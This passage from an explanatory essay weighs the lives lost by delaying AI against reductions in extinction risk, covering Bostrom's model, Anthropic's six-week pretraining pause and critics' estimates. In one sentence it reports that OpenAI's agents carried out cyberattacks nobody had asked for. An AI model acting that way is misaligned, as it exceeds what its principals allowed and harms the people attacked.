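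Bostrom's model gives a further reason to speed up ordinary medicine. If other research halved the death rate he assumes, the delay in the earlier example would grow from nine years to 19, because fewer people would die while safety researchers worked. Bostrom himself says that if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. One critic complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom expects medical gains from AI to arrive slowly before superintelligence, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. Faster trials would therefore save patients directly and also reduce the number of people who die while superintelligence is delayed for safety.

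### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved the start of *pretraining*, the first stage, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

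Amodei has a personal reason to dislike delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he now wants the whole industry to slow down. His September essay argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, and that an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. Like Bostrom, he would put most of the delay late in AI development, though Bostrom would wait until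 superintelligence exists.

The number of lives lost to Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining depends on how much it slows progress. If AI could eventually prevent every death and its medical benefits all arrived six weeks later, about seven million more people would die. To offset that among people now alive, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 1,100. But Anthropic continued its other research, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. If the medical benefits were delayed by three days, at most about 500,000 more people would die, and lowering the risk by one in 16,000 would be enough. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the risk fell. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That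 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether it was a real pause, since the company might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic will also try a rule that is closer to selective acceleration. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable, but the rule does not restrict research in biology. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He calculates that the rule would gain humanity only 84 days over six more generations of models, and he wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

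Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and thinks that making the risk of extinction very small will take many years. By the same arithmetic, a five-year pause could lead to up to 310 million deaths, so it would have to lower that risk by about four percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Lifland's view implies that a long pause could do this, but Barnett doubts that the risk is that high to begin with.
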